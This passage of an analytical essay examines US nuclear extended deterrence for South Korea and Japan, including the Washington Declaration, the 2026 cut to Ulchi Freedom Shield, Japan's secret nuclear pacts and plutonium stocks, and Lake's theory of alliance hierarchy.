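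The committee did not settle South Korean doubts. Fear of abandonment had once been largely confined to the far right of the opposition, but the Carnegie Endowment (2017) found that it had spread, mainly because North Korea's missiles were improving rapidly. A missile that could reach California raised de Gaulle's question again. In *ROK-U.S. CNI and Extended Deterrence Credibility*, Yi (2025), a South Korean naval officer, phrases the question as whether the United States would give up Los Angeles for Seoul.

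In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that if the threat grew worse, South Korea might bring American nuclear weapons back or build its own. An article in War on the Rocks pointed out that allies under the umbrella had rarely said such things since the Cold War. Many South Korean officials shared Yoon's view. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Crisis of Credibility*, Seoul's actual policy was to ask for more visible signs of commitment, more involvement in nuclear planning, and a role in nuclear decisions during a crisis.

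### The Washington Declaration

Yoon got much of this three months later. The Biden administration's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Yoon Suk Yeol* (2023), usually called the Washington Declaration, set up a Nuclear Consultative Group for officials from both countries to discuss nuclear and strategic planning. American nuclear forces would visit South Korea more often, starting with a ballistic missile submarine. South Korea's new strategic command would hold a tabletop exercise with the American command that runs the nuclear forces. The two militaries would plan how South Korean conventional forces could support an American nuclear operation.

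In return, South Korea declared "full confidence" in the American commitment and acknowledged the benefit of its "enduring reliance" on American nuclear weapons. Yoon reaffirmed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agreement under which the United States supplies civilian nuclear technology. Analysts told Park Chan-kyong of the *South China Morning Post* that Seoul had set aside the idea of building its own nuclear arsenal in exchange for stronger protection. South Korea made no new legal concession, since it had belonged to the treaty for 48 years. But Yoon gave up the threat he had made in January, which makes the exchange look like West Germany's bargaining over the same treaty in the 1960s.

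South Korea's request for a role in crisis decisions went largely unmet. The United States promised to "make every effort to consult" South Korea before any use of nuclear weapons on the peninsula. Biden said at the time that this meant consulting allies "when it's appropriate", according to The Korea Daily's *Korea, U.S. enhance extended deterrence against North's nuclear threats*. The United States had made its NATO allies much the same promise in 1962, with the words "time and circumstances permitting". The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the new pledge created no formal legal requirement. In the Nautilus Institute's *Dissecting the Washington Declaration*, Peter Hayes argues more harshly that "every effort" leaves the United States free to do as it likes. He adds that consultation after a North Korean nuclear attack assumes that the South Korean president is still alive.

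Both governments also had North Korea and South Korea in mind when they created the group. Vipin Narang, an American political scientist who later co-chaired it for the Pentagon, has said that it was meant to prevent a South Korean bomb as much as to deter a North Korean one. (He is not the Narang who studied the design of defence pacts.) An ally that joins such a consultative body gets information, and its protector learns early what the ally is thinking.

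### Joining Korean forces to American weapons

In July 2024 South Korea and the United States signed, but did not publish, guidelines for nuclear deterrence and nuclear operations on the Korean Peninsula. South Korea's defence ministry described them as a set of "principles and procedures" for officials and commanders, according to The Korea Times' *South Korea, US ink joint nuclear deterrence guidelines* (2024). A U.S. Department of War statement on the meeting that completed the review lists protecting secrets, communicating in a crisis and planning among the group's other work.

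The main military project is conventional-nuclear integration, which gives South Korean forces the kind of work that Lewis had looked for in 2010. If the American president ordered a bomber to carry out a nuclear strike on a North Korean missile base, South Korean aircraft could escort the bomber and destroy the radars and anti-aircraft missiles on its route. South Korean intelligence could help locate the target. At the same time, the South could fire its own conventional missiles at the North's leaders, a plan it calls Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation. American crews would handle the nuclear weapon throughout.

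Yi supports integration but finds that the allies have never clearly defined it. South Korea has no American bombs on its territory and no plans for aircraft that could carry them. Yi warns that unless the two militaries combine their forces, integration will be a new name for fighting separately and sharing information. South Korea set up its strategic command in October 2024 to carry out integration.

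Even a well-integrated operation would give Seoul little control. If Seoul refused to send its escorts, the US president could launch from a submarine instead, as he could if Belgium grounded its pilots. In practice, Seoul would gain knowledge, because planning an escort mission requires learning something about the weapon, the route and the timing.

South Korean officials presented the guidelines as a larger gain than this. Yoon's deputy national security adviser, Kim Tae-hyo, told reporters that American nuclear weapons were now "specifically being assigned to missions on the Korean Peninsula", VOA reported. Two South Korean scholars, Hanbyeol Sohn and Kyung Suk Lee, wrote two years later that Washington had put off any such assignment. Kim may have meant that American planners now prepare missions for Korea, while Sohn and Lee may have meant that the planners have set aside no particular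 weapons for those missions. Kim also had a political reason to make the guidelines sound strong. Sohn advises South Korea's National Security Office, so his account carries some weight.

Both presidents who approved the guidelines soon left office. Biden's term ended in January 2025, and Yoon was removed after declaring martial law in December 2024. The Nuclear Consultative Group outlasted them, which shows that it was more than a personal arrangement between them. ABC Color's *Seúl y Washington reincorporan la desnuclearización norcoreana a un informe nuclear clave* (2026) reported that the group's communiqué omitted North Korea and its disarmament for the first time in 2025, and that the group put denuclearisation back in June 2026. At the June meeting the two sides also signed rules for protecting the group's secrets, according to Prokerala's *South Korea, US reaffirm goal of North Korea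 denuclearisation* (2026).

### The order of August 2026

Every August the American and South Korean militaries rehearse the defence of South Korea in an exercise called Ulchi Freedom Shield. The 2026 exercise involved 18,000 South Korean soldiers and was to run for 11 days from 17 August. The day before it began, President Trump announced on social media that he had told his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to "substantially reduce" it, adding that it was too late to cancel.

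The Korea Times' *Trump orders Pentagon to 'substantially' reduce S. Korea-US military exercises* (2026) quotes Trump's reasons. He cited his good relationship with North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, and said the exercises were expensive and sent a hostile signal to a country that had been "unthreatening and respectful". North Korea had launched ballistic missiles that month. Trump also complained that he had asked South Korea to help denuclearise Iran, with which the United States was at war, and been told "No thanks".

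South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Hyun, told parliament that neither his government nor American officials had known about the order in advance. On Tuesday the American commander in South Korea, General Xavier Brunson, discussed the president's post with the defence minister for about 20 minutes. By Wednesday the allies had agreed, at American request, to end the exercise on Friday 21 August, six days early. *S. Korea, US shorten UFS exercise, scale back field drills* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the first phase, which practised defence against an attack, went ahead. The counteroffensive phase was expected to be dropped, and some of the 14 large field exercises would shrink, move to later in the year or continue with South Korean troops alone.

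No agreement required Trump to ask first. The defence treaty does not mention exercises, and the promise to consult covers only the use of nuclear weapons. The order is still the best available test of how far the new procedures bind a president, and they did not bind him at all. A consultative group connects the two defence ministries, so it cannot warn an ally about a decision that the president has not shared with his own officials. A president could decide to use or withhold nuclear weapons in the same way. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey objected that the allies should decide on exercises together.

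The procedures did affect how officials carried out the order. Officials kept the defensive phase, and the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, said the drills dropped in August would take place later and the year's total of 159 field exercises was unchanged. Cho denied that Washington had simply notified Seoul, since Ahn had taken part in the talks that followed the post. The Pentagon said its own training had not suffered. ABC News' *South Korean and US militaries shorten drills by about half* (2026) reported that many experts disagreed with the Pentagon's claim.

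Trump's complaint about Iran connects the order to Snyder's two fears. South Korea reduced its risk of entrapment by staying out of a war it had not chosen, and Trump cited that refusal when he cut an exercise meant to reassure Seoul. He had already called South Korea "not helpful" in April, pointing to the American troops he kept there in harm's way. He might have cut the exercise even if Seoul had agreed to help, since he had stopped exercises once before, after meeting Kim in Singapore in 2018, when there was no quarrel over Iran.

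President Lee Jae Myung's government did not protest. His office said it hoped Trump and Kim's friendly relationship would lead to dialogue, and South Korean conservatives accused it of putting diplomacy ahead of security. Lee may have welcomed a chance of talks, but a government that depends on American troops also has reasons to keep its complaints private. North Korea did not immediately respond to Trump's gesture. On the Wednesday, before Seoul announced the cut, its state news agency had denounced the drills as "frantic" and blamed them on the United States and its "vassal forces".

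In late August the two foreign ministers promised to maintain the combined defence posture, according to The Express Tribune's *US, South Korea agree to closely cooperate* (2026). But the allies then postponed their annual defence ministers' meeting from the autumn to early 2027, which the Pentagon blamed on scheduling conflicts. It was the first time since 1998 that the meeting had slipped into the following year, according to Jeong's Korean news report *한미 국방장관, SCM 내년초 개최키로* (2026).

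The delay matters to Seoul because it could hold up the transfer of wartime command. At present an American general would lead the combined forces of both countries in a war. South Korea wants one of its own generals to take over and had hoped to fix a target year by the end of 2026. Bahk (2026), in *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027*, expects the postponement to set this back. In September the two governments spoke of accelerating the transfer, but in October they promised only to complete it in a timely manner. Seoul's new defence minister, Kang Shin-chul, would not confirm a proposed date of 2028, according to Bahk's *Defense minister says Hegseth dismissed talk of alliance strains as 'fake news'* (2026).

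The Nuclear Consultative Group has kept to its schedule. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026) reports that its seventh meeting is due in Washington on 7 and 8 December 2026. The United States will send a deputy assistant secretary, a rank below Narang's post when he co-chaired the group in 2024. NATO's equivalent body meets at ministerial level.

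### Who should deliver the weapon

Three weeks before Trump's order, Narang gave a speech to a symposium held by South Korea's strategic command. He called the denuclearisation of North Korea close to a delusion for now, and said that a South Korean bomb would bring long-term pain and risk. He saw strengthening American extended deterrence as the sensible course between them. He advised against returning land-based nuclear weapons to South Korea or copying NATO's nuclear sharing, because weapons based there might not be fully usable in practice and the nuclear mission could distract South Korean forces from their conventional work. He preferred a low-yield nuclear cruise missile that American submarines would carry and American crews would fire.

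Sohn and Lee (2026), in *The Goldilocks Fallacy*, reply that Narang has treated three separate questions as one:

- **Designation:** has the United States set aside particular weapons for a war in Korea?
- **Deployment:** are those weapons on the peninsula or somewhere else?
- **Role:** who would fire or drop them?

Narang's objections concern deployment. He argues that weapons stored on a narrow peninsula would be an early target and could make a crisis harder to control. Sohn and Lee largely accept this, but argue that the United States could still set aside submarine missiles for Korea and let South Korean officers help choose the targets, without moving any warheads. They also point out that Narang is open to a larger nuclear role for allies in Europe. His reason for treating the two regions differently is that Europe is a continent and the Pacific is a vast ocean. Sohn and Lee answer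 that geography may determine where weapons should be placed, but does not justify excluding South Koreans from planning their use.

They want South Korea to begin with designation and joint targeting, and to leave open whether its pilots might one day deliver American weapons. They worry most about a small North Korean nuclear attack, perhaps on an uninhabited island. A large American strike would be disproportionate, and they see no option between that and a conventional response. They overstate the gap, because the United States already has low-yield warheads on some submarine missiles, and its aircraft could bring bombs from home. But Narang agrees that the American options in the region are limited.

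Washington has reasons not to designate weapons for Korea. Setting some aside would make them harder to use elsewhere, and China and Russia would notice. Sohn and Lee say Washington could designate them quietly, as a matter of planning. But they also argue that a weapon deters only if the enemy knows about it, and a secret designation would neither frighten Pyongyang nor reassure the South Korean public.

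Their distinction works well for designation and less well for role. They concede that a South Korean pilot cannot drop a bomb stored in the United States, so ruling out deployment does rule out delivery, at least at short notice. Delivery would also give Seoul less than they imply, because it brings only a veto, and South Koreans mainly fear that the American president will do nothing. Joint targeting is the more useful request. West Germany won changes to the rules for nuclear use on its territory by arguing about targets and yields, although it had more bargaining power than South Korea has had.

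### What South Koreans tell pollsters

About 76 per cent of South Koreans support a national nuclear arsenal, according to Modern Diplomacy's *South Korea's Tactical Nuclear Question* (2026). In 2025 the Asan Institute, a private research institute in Seoul, reported the same level of support from a sample of about 1,000 adults. This was the highest level the institute had recorded since it first asked in 2010. Such surveys usually ask whether people favour or oppose a South Korean bomb, without mentioning the drawbacks.

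The Korea Institute for National Unification, a state research body, also asked about consequences when it interviewed 1,001 adults in the spring of 2023. About 60 per cent agreed that South Korea should have nuclear weapons if the North kept its own. When interviewers then named possible consequences one at a time, including economic sanctions and the end of the American alliance, support fell below 40 per cent. These consequences are plausible, since South Korea depends on trade and imports the fuel for its reactors, but they are not certain. *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation* (2025) asks whether the United States would coerce or accommodate a fellow democracy that wanted a bomb, and Lind and Press urge Washington to help.

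The institute also asked people to choose between keeping American troops and having a national bomb. In 2023, about 50 per cent chose the troops and 34 per cent the bomb. In 2024, about 45 per cent chose the bomb and 41 per cent the troops. The bomb's lead in 2024 is within the margin of error for a sample of 1,000, so that survey does not show that even a clear plurality would trade the alliance for a bomb. But the swing of about 20 points in the margin between the two options is too large to be chance. It came after the Washington Declaration and before Trump's return to office, so the new consultations had not made South Koreans more attached to the American troops.

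Greater trust in the United States might not reduce the demand for a bomb either. In some surveys, South Koreans with more confidence in the American commitment are also more likely to want nuclear weapons. They may expect the United States to tolerate a South Korean bomb, or want one for status. Many of them seem to want both a bomb and the umbrella, a combination that Washington refused Park.

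## Japan: protection, secrecy and a capacity held in reserve

Most South Koreans tell pollsters that they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Most Japanese oppose a Japanese bomb, and most also oppose having American nuclear weapons on their soil. Yet Japan relies on American nuclear weapons for its protection. Eisaku Sato, prime minister from 1964 to 1972, announced that policy and the renunciation of a Japanese bomb to parliament within two months of each other.

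### Sato's choice

China tested its first bomb in October 1964, a few weeks before Sato took office. That December he told the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, that if other countries had nuclear weapons it was only common sense for Japan to have them too. In January 1965 he went to Washington, where President Johnson reaffirmed the American commitment to defend Japan. Japanese records released in 2008 show that Sato also told McNamara he expected immediate American nuclear retaliation in a war with China, and that it could come from ships at sea. Historians disagree about whether he ever seriously wanted a bomb. He may have been bargaining for a firmer promise, as West Germany did a few years later.

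In December 1967 Sato told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that the country would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or permit their introduction. These became known as the three non-nuclear principles. The next month he presented them as one of four policies, alongside nuclear disarmament, peaceful nuclear energy and reliance on the American nuclear deterrent. But in 1969 he privately told an American ambassador that the principles were "nonsense".

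Between 1968 and 1970 a group of scholars secretly studied for the cabinet's research office whether Japan should build its own nuclear weapons instead of relying on American protection. They found that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs, but that the bombs would alarm its neighbours, isolate it, and do little to protect a population crowded into a few large cities.

Japan formally adopted the principles in 1971, according to the German broadcaster DW. Hung (2026) explains in *日本考慮增加緊急例外條款 允許美國核動力艦艇停靠港口加強核威懾*, a summary of Japanese press reports, that the first two also have a basis in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Japan ratified in 1976. The third is only a policy, and for decades the Japanese and US governments avoided settling in public what "introduction" meant.

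### The ships

When Japan and the United States revised their security treaty in January 1960, Washington promised to consult Tokyo before making major changes to the equipment of its forces in Japan, which both governments understood to include bringing in nuclear weapons. But the Japanese foreign minister, Aiichiro Fujiyama, and the American ambassador, Douglas MacArthur II, signed a secret "Record of Discussion". Japan Press Weekly's *Government reports on Japan-U.S secret pacts* gives the English text, which includes a clause exempting the existing procedures for American warships entering Japanese ports. American ships had carried nuclear weapons into those ports since the 1950s, so the United States concluded that they could continue without consultation.

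Japan's negotiators may not have understood the clause that way. In April 1963 Reischauer explained the American reading to Masayoshi Ohira, a later foreign minister, who did not object. Ministers nevertheless kept telling the Diet that a nuclear-armed ship would require consultation, and that none could have come because the United States had never asked for consultation. The National Security Archive recounts that American officials would neither confirm nor deny the presence of nuclear weapons, but added that they had always honoured their treaty obligations to Japan. This was true on the American reading of the treaty. New Zealand faced the same uncertainty in 1985 and turned the ship away, while Japanese governments admitted the ships and assured the public that they were not carrying nuclear weapons.

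These denials lasted until 2010. The year before, the Democratic Party of Japan had taken power from the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which had governed for most of the previous half-century. The new foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, ordered an inquiry. His officials searched 4,423 files and released 331 documents, according to the foreign ministry's 2010 report. He also asked six scholars to judge the evidence.

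The foreign ministry's summary of the scholars' findings, *いわゆる「密約」問題に関する有識者委員会報告書（概要）* (2010), distinguishes between narrow and broad senses of "secret pact". In the narrow sense, it is a hidden written agreement that differs in an important way from what the governments have published. In the broad sense, it can be a tacit understanding with the same effect. The scholars put the port calls in the broad category.

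The ministry's own investigators had reached the milder conclusion that each side had simply read the Record of Discussion differently. They found copies of it, but also many papers denying that the two governments had agreed on what it meant. Their explanation may be accurate for 1960, but it is less convincing after 1963, when Japanese ministers knew the American reading and let the ships in. A 1968 foreign ministry memorandum, which officials used to brief prime ministers until 1989, advised leaving the question unsettled.

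The scholars found that many important papers had disappeared. Kazuhiko Togo, a former head of the ministry's treaties bureau, testified that he had left his successor 58 documents on the subject in five red boxes, as The Japan Times' *Holes in diplomatic history* (2010) reports. Kyodo News' *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov't policy shift* (2010) mentions a media report that someone inside the ministry had ordered the disposal of some of the missing papers.

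### Okinawa

The United States had governed Okinawa since 1945 and kept around a thousand nuclear weapons there. In November 1969 Sato and President Nixon announced that the islands would return to Japan in 1972, and the Americans agreed to remove the weapons first. The two leaders also signed a secret minute stating that in a great emergency the United States would need to bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa, and that Japan would agree "without delay" once consulted. Sato's private envoy, the scholar Kei Wakaizumi, disclosed this in a book in 1994. In 2009 Sato's family revealed that it had the signed minute.

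The scholars decided that the minute was not a secret pact even in the broad sense, because they found no sign that Sato had passed it on to his successors and thought it added little to the public communiqué. This reading is generous, since a later president could have produced the minute in a crisis whether or not the prime minister of the day had heard of it. However, a promise that Sato had hidden from his own government might not have counted for much.

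Under the minute, the American president would still have had to consult Japan about Okinawa, but Sato had already promised to say yes. In NATO, the president could skip consultation if time was short.

### What voters could agree to

Japanese voters knew about the nuclear umbrella. Sato had announced the policy, the security treaty was public, and the LDP kept winning elections while defending both. This is reasonable evidence that many voters accepted American protection. Nuclear-armed ships in Yokosuka and Sasebo made those cities more likely targets, but voters had no comparable chance to accept or reject the ships because their government told them there were none.

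In *Politics of Well-Known Japanese "Secrets" Risk American Nuclear Umbrella*, Klingner (2010) plays down the revelations, arguing that the secrets were already familiar. In 1981 Reischauer had indeed told a Japanese newspaper about the port calls. But a voter who believed him still could not hold a minister to account for a policy the minister denied. Kiichi Miyazawa, a former prime minister who knew of the pact, told interviewers that "I don't know" was the only possible answer, according to NIDS, the defence ministry's research institute.

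Japan kept the alliance after the inquiry, so perhaps the public would have agreed to port calls by nuclear-armed ships if anyone had asked. But keeping the alliance was easy in 2010, because the United States had taken nuclear weapons off its surface ships nearly twenty years earlier and nobody had to decide whether to let an armed ship in.

The Japanese government also wanted secrecy. According to the record of a 1975 meeting between Foreign Minister Miyazawa and the American ambassador, James Hodgson, many American officials believed Japan had consented to the transit of nuclear weapons, and some found Tokyo's denials irritating. The Japan Times' *Secret pacts existed; denials 'dishonest'* reports that the scholars judged the LDP governments "dishonest". In this case, Japan's elected leaders were partly responsible for the public's lack of a say.

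### How close Japan is to a bomb

Japan has more nuclear latency than any other non-nuclear ally in Asia. At the end of 2024 it owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium. Roughly 8.6 tonnes were in Japan, and the rest was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor these stocks, counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the plutonium in Japan would be enough for more than a thousand. The plutonium comes from power reactors and contains isotopes that give off extra heat and neutrons, which makes a reliable weapon harder to design but does not rule one out.

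Japan also has a centrifuge plant at Rokkasho, in the north, that enriches uranium for reactor fuel. Engineers could in principle rearrange it to make weapons material. A much larger plant on the same site, designed to extract up to about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel, has fallen behind schedule more than two dozen times since construction began in 1993.

Japan's Epsilon space rocket burns solid fuel, as most modern long-range missiles do. In 2010 a Japanese capsule carrying asteroid dust survived re-entry at a higher speed than a warhead would reach. A space rocket still makes a poor missile, because it needs long preparation at a known launch pad, where an enemy could destroy it.

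Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon vary widely. Joe Biden, as vice president, said in 2016 that it could go nuclear "virtually overnight", and commentators often say six months. A Japanese government study obtained by the newspaper *Sankei* in 2006 estimated that a prototype warhead would take three to five years, several hundred engineers and 200 to 300 billion yen. The government study is more believable because Japan would have to remove the plutonium from IAEA inspection, turn it into metal, design the explosives that compress it, and probably carry out a test, for which such a crowded country has no obvious site.

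One warhead would not deter China, which could destroy a very small force before Japan used it. France took twelve years to get from its first test to its first missile submarine. Japan is richer and has better technology than France had in 1960, but it would probably still need most of a decade to build an adequate force, and it might have no protector during that time.

### A hedge or a by-product

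Some scholars, including Ariel Levite, who popularised the term "nuclear hedging", regard Japan as a leading example of a state that deliberately maintains the ability to build nuclear weapons. Their best evidence is a 1969 foreign ministry planning paper, which recommended that Japan have no nuclear weapons for the time being but always keep the economic and technical potential to make them. In 2011, when many Japanese wanted to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident, the LDP politician Shigeru Ishiba, a future prime minister, argued that Japan should keep its reactors partly because they would let it build warheads fairly quickly.

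The other explanation begins with energy. Japan has almost no oil or uranium, and from the 1950s its planners hoped for reactors that would produce more plutonium than they burned. Those reactors failed, but the power companies had already contracted to have their used fuel reprocessed. Stopping now would also be awkward because the prefecture that hosts Rokkasho accepted used fuel on the understanding that the plant would process it, and could demand that the companies take it back. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that so many ministries, companies and local governments have a say in Japanese nuclear policy that a secret turn to weapons would be very hard to organise.

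Energy policy explains the size of the stockpile better than hedging does. A government that wanted only a hedge would not need 44 tonnes of plutonium, and would not leave most of it in Europe. It would also have been reluctant to send the United States 331 kilograms of plutonium from a research facility, as Japan did in 2016. Much of that plutonium was better suited to weapons than the kind produced in power reactors. But the 1969 paper and Ishiba's remarks show that some officials and politicians valued the option to build weapons once Japan had it.

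The option also depends partly on the United States. In 1977 President Carter tried to stop Japan from opening its first reprocessing plant, then relented. A 1988 agreement gave Japan long-term American permission to reprocess fuel, which South Korea has never obtained on the same terms. Since 2018 either government has been able to end the agreement with six months' notice. If Japan exploded a nuclear device, Washington could demand the return of the material and equipment it had supplied.

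### What Japan hears and what it can ask for

In 2009 Japanese officials gave an American congressional commission a paper on the kinds of nuclear weapons they thought deterrence in Asia required. Some of them worried about plans to retire the nuclear version of the Tomahawk, a submarine-launched cruise missile. The Obama administration retired the missile anyway in 2010, but that year it started regular talks with Tokyo, called the Extended Deterrence Dialogue.

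Japanese foreign and defence ministry officials meet their American counterparts to discuss threats, forces, missile defence and arms control (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Japan-U.S. Extended Deterrence Dialogue*, 2026). The Americans also show them some of the weapons. The June 2023 meeting was at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, home of the B-2 nuclear bomber (U.S. Department of War, *Joint Statement on U.S.-Japan Extended Deterrence Dialogue*, 2023). In July 2024 the two countries' foreign and defence ministers themselves met on the subject, raising the talks' political level.

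In December 2024 the Japanese and American governments completed guidelines for extended deterrence but have not published them. They said only that the guidelines strengthen existing procedures for consultation and communication, and cover public messages to adversaries and the support Japanese forces can give. According to Japanese press reports, the guidelines also let Tokyo state its views on American nuclear use through the alliance's crisis channel. No published text gives Japan even the promise to "make every effort to consult" that Seoul obtained with its consultative group.

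Japan apparently uses such openings to ask for more nuclear pressure rather than less. In July 2025 the news agency Kyodo reported on a command exercise from early 2024 that simulated a war over Taiwan. When China hinted at using nuclear weapons, Japan's top officer urged the Americans to answer with a nuclear threat, and after some reluctance they did. The exercise shows that Japan's military leaders were more worried about American restraint than about American recklessness. It does not show what a president would do, because it carried no risk of real nuclear war.

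The United States most recently officially reaffirmed its nuclear commitment to Japan at a meeting in Tokyo on 8 and 9 June 2026. In the *Joint Statement on the June 2026 Japan-U.S. Extended Deterrence Dialogue* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the United States commits itself to defending Japan with its full range of capabilities, "including nuclear", and Japan reaffirms its support for American forces and operations. The delegations ran a tabletop exercise and discussed the modernisation of American nuclear forces, and the Japanese side briefed the Americans on the security strategy it was rewriting.

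### Relaxing the third principle

That rewriting has reopened the question of the ships. Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, had long wanted to change the third principle. According to Japan Press Weekly, she wrote in a 2024 book that as a minister she had asked for its removal from the current National Security Strategy. Her colleagues refused, which she "still regrets". The Kathmandu Post's *Japan PM wavers on nuclear arms question in sign of possible shift* (2025) reported that in November 2025 she would not tell the Diet that the principles would survive the next strategy, saying "I cannot make a definitive statement."

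A large election victory in early 2026 strengthened Takaichi's position, and the Carnegie Endowment thought she might use it to loosen the principles. Her junior coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, called in June for a "realistic review" of the third. At Nagasaki in August she said the government still upheld all three, but declined to discuss the new wording. By October she was telling the Diet that there was "still room for discussion" about it (Xinhua, *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles*, 2026).

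The government now seems likely to keep the principles but add an exception for emergencies. Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) traces the idea to Okada, the minister who had exposed the secret pacts. In March 2010 he told a Diet committee that Japan might one day be unable to protect itself without letting a nuclear-armed American ship make a temporary port call. He said the government of the day would then have to stake its political future on the decision and explain it to the public. Every later government has accepted this statement. Lin's *视频丨日本在野党高层强调应坚持"无核三原则"* (2026) reports that the LDP's policy chief, Takayuki Kobayashi, said on television on 6 December 2026 that the exception was not ruled out.

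According to Associated Press' *PM mulls review of Japan's non-nuclear weapons principles*, supporters of a change argue that the third principle weakens American deterrence. An enemy might doubt that the United States could use its nuclear weapons effectively if it could not move them through Japanese ports. But Hung reports that many LDP lawmakers who specialise in defence see little practical meaning in the exception, and that a foreign ministry official expects more risk than benefit because of how other countries would react. Missile submarines are the only American vessels that still carry nuclear weapons, and they are safer at sea than in port.

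The exception could matter more in the 2030s. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its attack submarines, which regularly visit Yokosuka and Sasebo. Washington would presumably still refuse to say which submarines carried it. A Japanese government would have to ask before each visit, assume that the submarine was not carrying the missile, or go back to issuing assurances that it could not check.

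Writing the exception down would at least tell voters about a policy that earlier governments hid. But Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約への参加こそ、非核三原則を守る道*, argues that a cabinet should not change the principles without a debate in the Diet, which has repeatedly endorsed them by unanimous resolution. The LDP's proposals for the new strategy, published in June, did not mention them. By 20 November, 500 local assemblies, about 28 per cent of the total, had petitioned the national government to keep the principles or make them law, according to a count in the Communist Party's newspaper, *非核三原則守れ ５００議会* (2026). A 90-year-old survivor of the Nagasaki bombing told the local broadcaster NCC, in *核「持ち込ませず」に例外明記案* (2026), that an exception gains power once a government creates it.

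### Protection without enthusiasm

In a poll from June and July 2026, 76 per cent of respondents wanted to uphold the three non-nuclear principles (Xinhua, *76 pct in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles*, 2026), and 77 per cent opposed nuclear sharing with the United States (Global Times, *日本最新民调公布*, 2026).

Other polls show less agreement. In a poll by the broadcaster NHK, 59 per cent wanted to defend the principles and 33 per cent did not (Sputnik, *民调：多数日本民众支持坚持"无核三原则"*, 2026). When Jiji Press asked in December 2025 about reviewing the principles, particularly the third, only 46.6 per cent wanted to keep the current policy and 28.2 per cent favoured a review. Opposition to a Japanese bomb is stronger. In January 2026, 62.6 per cent disagreed with a senior official who had said Japan should have nuclear weapons, and 16.7 per cent agreed (Jiji Press, *60 Pct in Japan Oppose Possessing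 Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

Japanese views of the United States as a protector are mixed. *UTokyo ROLES Survey* (Goroku, Iida and colleagues, 2026) questioned 2,146 people online in February. More of them believed that the American umbrella protects Japan than did not, and most thought that the United States would probably intervene if China, Russia or North Korea attacked. But about half also saw the United States as a threat to Japan's security. Asked to pick up to three imminent dangers, 37.8 per cent chose being dragged into other countries' wars, slightly more than the 34.7 per cent who chose an attack on Japan.

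Le-Thu (2026), in *The Allies Who Cannot Afford to Quit America*, finds the same unease in nearly every Asian capital, where governments have become less certain that Washington would keep its commitments. Allies have faced tariffs and accusations of freeloading, and during the Iran war the United States moved missile-defence interceptors from South Korea to the Middle East. They still want more American involvement, because they see no other way to deter China as effectively. Asia has no equivalent of NATO, and most American allies there have no duty to defend one another. Nor do they have a neighbour that might serve as a second nuclear protector, as France might in Europe.

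Japan is meanwhile building up its conventional forces. Its defence spending is on track to reach 2 per cent of national income ahead of the 2027 target, after decades below 1 per cent. It has also bought conventionally armed American Tomahawk missiles that can reach the Chinese mainland, though it would still rely on American targeting data to aim them.

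## Do these alliances amount to domination?

An ally that needs American help to aim or repair its own missiles depends on the United States, but it is not necessarily dominated, just as a patient can depend on a surgeon without being under her rule. The political scientists David Lake and Alexander Lanoszka and the philosopher Philip Pettit give different accounts of when dependence deprives a weaker state of its freedom.

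### Protection in exchange for authority

Scholars of international relations usually describe states as being in anarchy because no world government rules them. Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, accepts this for the world as a whole but argues that one state can still have authority over another. He defines authority as a right to give orders that the other side feels a duty to obey. This right comes from an exchange, not from law. The dominant state supplies order, above all protection from attack, and in return the people of the weaker state treat its commands as legitimate.

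Lake's theory applies the idea of a social contract to states, which trade some of their sovereignty for protection. The resulting hierarchy ranges from ordinary diplomacy to empire, depending on how many of the ally's decisions the protector can rightfully make. A protector might, for example, have the authority to stop an ally from joining a rival but not to order it into a war.

This only partly describes the nuclear alliances. Lake expects weaker states to join their protector's wars, though often only in name. Park sent soldiers to Vietnam, but Harold Wilson refused to, and Lee Jae Myung's government stayed out of the war with Iran. Wilson's and Lee's governments evidently did not think Washington had a right to order them to fight. The president's control of American bombs is not authority over anyone else either, since he is deciding about his own country's weapons. Washington exercises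 authority when it tells an ally what it may do, as when it told South Korea not to buy a French plutonium plant.

Nobody can observe authority directly, so Lake measures conditions he thinks accompany it. Half of his index of security hierarchy is the number of American troops in a country divided by its population. By this measure, 30,000 soldiers count for twenty times as much in a country of 3 million people as in one of 60 million.

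The other half is a lack of independent alliances, meaning alliances with states that are not also American allies. Lake counts a country's partners in such alliances, adds one for the country itself, and divides one by the total. An American ally with no outside partners therefore scores 1, and an ally with three scores a quarter. A country with no American alliance scores zero. Lake scales each half so that the highest score in 1995 equals 1, adds the two halves, and scales the sum in the same way.

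Panama had the highest total on the index in 1995, probably with the top score on both halves. If so, an ally with no outside partners and no American troops would still score half as much. The index does not account for nuclear weapons.

In *Escape from the State of Nature*, Lake (2007) used this measure to test whether states get anything for the sovereignty they give up. He compared countries' places in the American hierarchy between 1950 and 2000 with their defence spending as a share of national income. Countries in hierarchical relationships spent significantly less, and he concluded that "subordination pays".

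Miles Williams estimates the size of the effect in *Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of teaching notes that reanalyses Lake's data with a different statistical model, allowing for income, democracy, military strength, other alliances and current disputes. The model implies that a country with Panama's 1995 score would spend a share of national income on defence about 77 per cent smaller than a similar country with a score of zero. If the country would otherwise have spent 4 per cent, it would spend about 0.9 per cent. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 38 to 91 per cent, and few countries scored nearly as high as Panama. For a country halfway up the scale, the predicted reduction is about half.

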